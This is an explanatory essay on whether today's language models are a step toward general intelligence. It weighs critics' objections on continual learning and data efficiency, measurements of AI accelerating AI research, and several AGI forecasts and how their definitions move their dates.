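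To judge whether current models are a step toward general intelligence, it helps to ask whether their approach has a known limit, as propellers do, and whether progress extends to the abilities that seemed to be missing. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This faster progress could still stop short of general intelligence. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the results, and warned that it may not be general. The jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of a step toward general intelligence, because earlier models could hardly discover the rules of an unfamiliar game.

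Failed predictions about the limits of language models are also relevant. In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the example of someone pushing a table with an object on it. He said that no text explains that the object moves with the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. ChatGPT could answer such questions within a year. One mistaken example does not refute LeCun's whole position, but it is a reason to ask critics which failures they expect to last.

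### LeCun, Sutton and the detour view

In 2023, LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, called large language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, a remark Goertzel quotes. LeCun has kept to that view, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company that builds what he calls world models.

A world model predicts how a situation will change after a given action, so a machine can test a plan before carrying it out. LeCun wants machines to learn such models mainly from video and other sensory data. In his preferred design, the network predicts an abstract summary of the next scene rather than every pixel, because details such as the movement of each leaf on a windy day are unpredictable and mostly irrelevant. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned this way from over a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Afterwards,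 it could direct robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories to pick up objects and put them elsewhere, with success rates of roughly 65% to 80%.

V-JEPA 2 is a deep network trained by gradient descent. LeCun objects to predicting text, but he expects deep learning to be a large part of the answer. His view therefore doesn't support the argument that a model can't be a step toward AGI because it is only deep learning.

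He has also given a mathematical argument against generating text one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the chance of error per token, e, is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The arithmetic is right, but current models do not fit the assumptions. Reasoning models often backtrack after a mistake, so an error need not make the final answer wrong, and they now solve problems that take tens of thousands of tokens.

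Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to using human text as a starting point for general intelligence. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say. Animals, he said, learn to predict what will happen by acting, finding out whether they were right and adjusting throughout their lives. In Sutton's view, a language model has no goal in the outside world, so it has no standard for judging which actions are better. He said that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

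That description fits pretraining well but later training less well. A model that writes a program and receives a reward when the program passes its tests is learning from what happened. Sutton can reply that this learning normally stops at release, but then his objection is about continual learning. He can also point to AlphaGo Zero, which beat its predecessor without training on human games. However, AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in a perfect simulator, and nobody has a perfect simulator of a hospital or a marriage. Text may be a useful substitute for experience that would be slow or dangerous to collect.

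The Decoder reported in 2026 that a growing number of researchers considered the language-model approach a dead end and were working on new architectures.

### The view that current methods will suffice

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued the opposing case in a February 2026 interview. He thought that pretraining and reinforcement learning on a wide enough range of tasks might produce models that generalise to nearly everything, and that a context of a million tokens already allows the equivalent of days of human learning. On this view, continual learning may be unnecessary, and researchers will probably solve it soon if it is needed.

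OpenAI has been similarly confident. The Decoder quotes Greg Brockman describing GPT-5.5 as in many ways "a beginning point", and the company's chief scientist promised big improvements. These came within months, at least on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

One inductive argument that current models are a step toward general intelligence is that abilities critics called missing have repeatedly appeared after more training, so the remaining ones will too. Dreyfus's warning applies directly to this argument, because the abilities that appeared first may have been the ones that suited the method.

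Another argument that current models are a step toward general intelligence is that they can do research. Even if LeCun is right that AGI requires world models of a kind that no language model will ever become, a language model that runs thousands of experiments on world models could still bring AGI much closer. A critic who says language models are no step at all would also have to show that they cannot help researchers find the missing idea. That is hard to argue now that language models have supplied the main ideas for solutions to open problems in mathematics.

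### Continual learning

Lasting learning from experience is the ability critics most often say current models lack, and GPT-5 scored zero on it in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The three main ways for developers to provide it are notes, long contexts and parameter updates.

Written notes work well for whatever people can put into words. They have improved models' play in several games, and an agent can read its notes months later. In June 2025, Patel illustrated what notes leave out with an imagined saxophone lesson. Each pupil plays one note badly, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next pupil plays from those instructions. However many pupils took a turn, none would learn to play well. Much of what an employee learns in the first six months, such as which of a client's complaints to take seriously, may be similarly hard to write down. But it may be easier than Patel's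 example suggests, since office work is already done largely in text.

A long context keeps the original experience instead of a summary. Several leading models accept about a million tokens, or 750,000 words, which a person would take about 50 hours to read. Someone who takes in 150 words a minute over a working year of 2,000 hours takes in 18 million words, or 24 million tokens. Holding that year in context would require 576 times as many comparisons as holding a million tokens, because standard attention compares every pair of tokens. In practice, the software running the model compresses old material, so the system relies on notes again.

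Updating the parameters would be closest to what brains do, but it can damage earlier learning. For example, in the one-parameter model "output = w × input", training on an input of 2 and an output of 6 brings w to 3. If a later task requires an output of 10 for the same input, training moves w to 5, and the model gets the first task wrong. A large network has far more parameters, but its tasks still share them. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

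Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% at the end, about what a network without nonlinear functions achieves. Resetting a small share of the least-used units during training prevented the decline. Standard deep learning therefore has a weakness here, but a modest change to it helped, at least in networks far smaller than a language model.

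In a 2025 experiment at MIT, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a language model turn a passage into study notes and then train on those notes. It answered 47% of questions about the passage from memory, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. But when it trained on notes from one passage after another, it began to forget the earlier ones.

Some companies already use data from users to update their models. Cursor, which makes programming software, wrote in September 2025 that it retrained its autocomplete model several times a day on suggestions that users had accepted or rejected. This is a kind of continual learning, but the model is shared, so it learns what suits users in general and not the details of a particular user's work. Chatbot developers do something similar more slowly when they release new versions, and they can avoid most of the forgetting by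 mixing new data with old.

These results suggest that continual learning is an unsolved engineering problem for deep learning, though partial solutions are improving. They do not show that anything about neural networks makes it impossible. How much it matters depends on the definition of AGI. A machine would need it to learn a trade over several years, but might not need it to do a week's work from a good set of notes.

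### Sample efficiency

The other common complaint is that models need too much data. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have but learn and reason much better.

Language models train on far more words than a child encounters. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest in which researchers train language models on child-sized datasets, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words, which is 270,000 times as many. Part of the difference is that the models cover more than any child learns, including tax law, organic chemistry and over a hundred languages. On tests that were largely about grammar, the best entries in the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, outscored some models trained on trillions of words.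 Learning grammar therefore seems to take much less text than learning general knowledge.

Words are also only part of what a child takes in. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At 3 bytes a token, a training set of 30 trillion tokens is about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Measured in bytes, a small child has received as much data as a large language model. LeCun uses this comparison to argue for learning from video, but it also weakens the claim that children learn from very little data. However, visual data is highly repetitive, and children who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason without it, so the amount of visual data can't fully explain how children learn.

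Defenders of current models add that people inherit much of their learning from evolution. Amodei places pretraining between evolution and a person's own learning. If he is right, the fair comparison is how much new experience a pretrained model and a person each need for a new task. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the best models need less than people do.

This reply is partly right. Evolution may have supplied a good brain design and good rules for learning. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, or about 750 megabytes at 2 bits each, while GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes. Evolution can't have stored anything like the contents of a language model in the genome, and it didn't store English. Children therefore seem to learn language from less data than models need, and nobody has fully explained how.

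Models' inefficient use of data only makes training expensive for subjects with plenty of text, but it is a more serious obstacle where data is scarce, as with a rare disease or the habits of a single firm.

Physical skill is an extreme case, because the web contains few records of what hands feel and do. Robots have improved by borrowing from language models. The company Physical Intelligence builds its robot controllers on a pretrained model of images and text, then trains them on recordings of robot movements. In November 2025 it showed a robot using one of these controllers to make espresso for most of a day. The pretrained model is a step toward such a robot because it is a component of it, even though it could never have learned to steam milk from text alone. A robot that makes coffee in one prepared setting is still far from having a plumber's competence. How much that matters again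 depends on how AGI is defined, since many definitions leave out physical work.

### What researchers expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the best-known survey on the question in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in academia and 19% in corporate research. Most respondents (76%) considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

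The survey question was only about method, though people often cite the result as a verdict that language models are not a step toward AGI. A researcher who thought AGI would be a language model plus one new kind of memory could have answered "unlikely" and still regarded today's models as most of the way to AGI. The wording also doesn't specify whether "scaling up" includes more reinforcement learning. The respondents chose to take part, were mostly academics, and answered before nearly all of the results of 2026.

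*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes a later survey that asked when AGI will arrive. It was the spring 2026 round of LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of specialists at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median answer was 2050. The panel answered in April and May, when leading models still scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so its members may well have changed their minds since.

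Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report*, in which the investor Nathan Benaich simply predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026. Benaich grades his predictions each year. Of the previous year's ten, two came true, five came partly true and three failed. Lee complains that nobody will be able to grade the 2027 prediction without a definition of AGI.

### AI's share in AI research

Whether models speed up AI research is easier to measure, and the two most detailed accounts appeared in November 2026.

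METR spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examining internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup.

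The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own figures on tasks that researchers handed to agents and that the agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures.

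| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. The figures understate the gain if researchers gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to hand over only suitable tasks. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents.

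If agents with a 46% success rate did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.9 times as fast (1 / 0.54). Real gains would be smaller, because people have to check the agents' work and redo failures, and because experiments need chips as well as staff. Still, both accounts are good evidence that current models are a step toward AGI in that they are useful research tools, provided that the research is heading toward AGI.

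### How the definition moves the forecast

METR's report had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group forecasts three milestones, and only one of them resembles AGI as most people understand it:

- An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a *superhuman AI researcher*, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.
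- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group had originally used METR's time horizons to predict when the automated coder would arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that this method has serious weaknesses, partly because it's unclear what horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. By then the group preferred a new method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

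The forecasts changed sharply on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and give a 35–65% chance that a top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They infer from METR's report that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. (If accelerations multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) That puts the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that progress on measurable predictions was only about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

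Several simple extrapolations support the new dates. Most point to the second half of 2027, and one points to mid-2028. But even the group's most aggressive model had assigned less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. A model that failed so badly needs revision, but the revision rests mainly on one report with a wide range of error and much of its evidence redacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers the same evidence and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also notes that people who compare "timelines" often mean different things, such as when a capability arrives, when it affects the physical world, or when people can no longer change course.

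Public forecasting questions have the advantage of written conditions. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has one on "weakly general" AI, which it opened in January 2020. It requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense pronoun puzzles;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
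- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The same system must also be able to explain what it is doing. In late July 2026 the question was still open, and the forecasters' median date was 3 September 2027.

Models can prove famous theorems, but forecasters are still waiting for one that can pass a school exam under the required conditions. The limit on SAT papers is hard to satisfy for a model trained on most of the web, and someone has to run all the tests on one system. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting whether anyone will bother to meet the exact conditions. A trader on Mantic's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against an early date because of the Atari game and the single-system rule. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 2026 in early 2025 and June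 2028 in June 2026, and the median came forward by over nine months within weeks.

The Metaculus question on full AGI is much more demanding in one respect. An AI system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly on the MMLU exam and a set of programming problems, and be able to assemble a complicated model car when connected to a suitable robot. In July, the median forecast was 8 November 2030. The Longterm Wiki cautions that a system could pass all of these tests and still be unable to replace human workers.

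| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 (median) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 (median) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Top-decile performance at 90% of non-physical work, with a cost limit | 2050 (median) |

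Many of the same people probably forecast both Metaculus dates, so the 38-month gap between the dates is largely due to the different definitions. The gap between Metaculus and LEAP is harder to interpret because the forecasters also differ.

A forecaster's date for AGI can move by years depending on how "AGI" is defined, even if her expectations about AI stay the same. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that AI will match experts at all desk work by 2029 and a 70% chance by 2031, and gives the same chances for a robot that can build the model car. If "AGI" means desk work only, her median is 2029. If it means both, and the two are independent, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% by 2029 and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% by 2031, so her median is just after 2031. The delay is shorter if the same breakthroughs would bring both.

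In June 2025, Patel expected an AI that could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and one that learned on the job as easily as a person by 2032. He based both forecasts on the same view of the technology, and the second date was four years later because it required continual learning.

None of these definitions refers to deep learning, so knowing that a model is a variant of it can change a forecast only by changing how soon the forecaster expects a particular requirement to be met. For example, someone persuaded by LeCun might barely change her date for an automated coder but add ten years to her date for the model car requirement.
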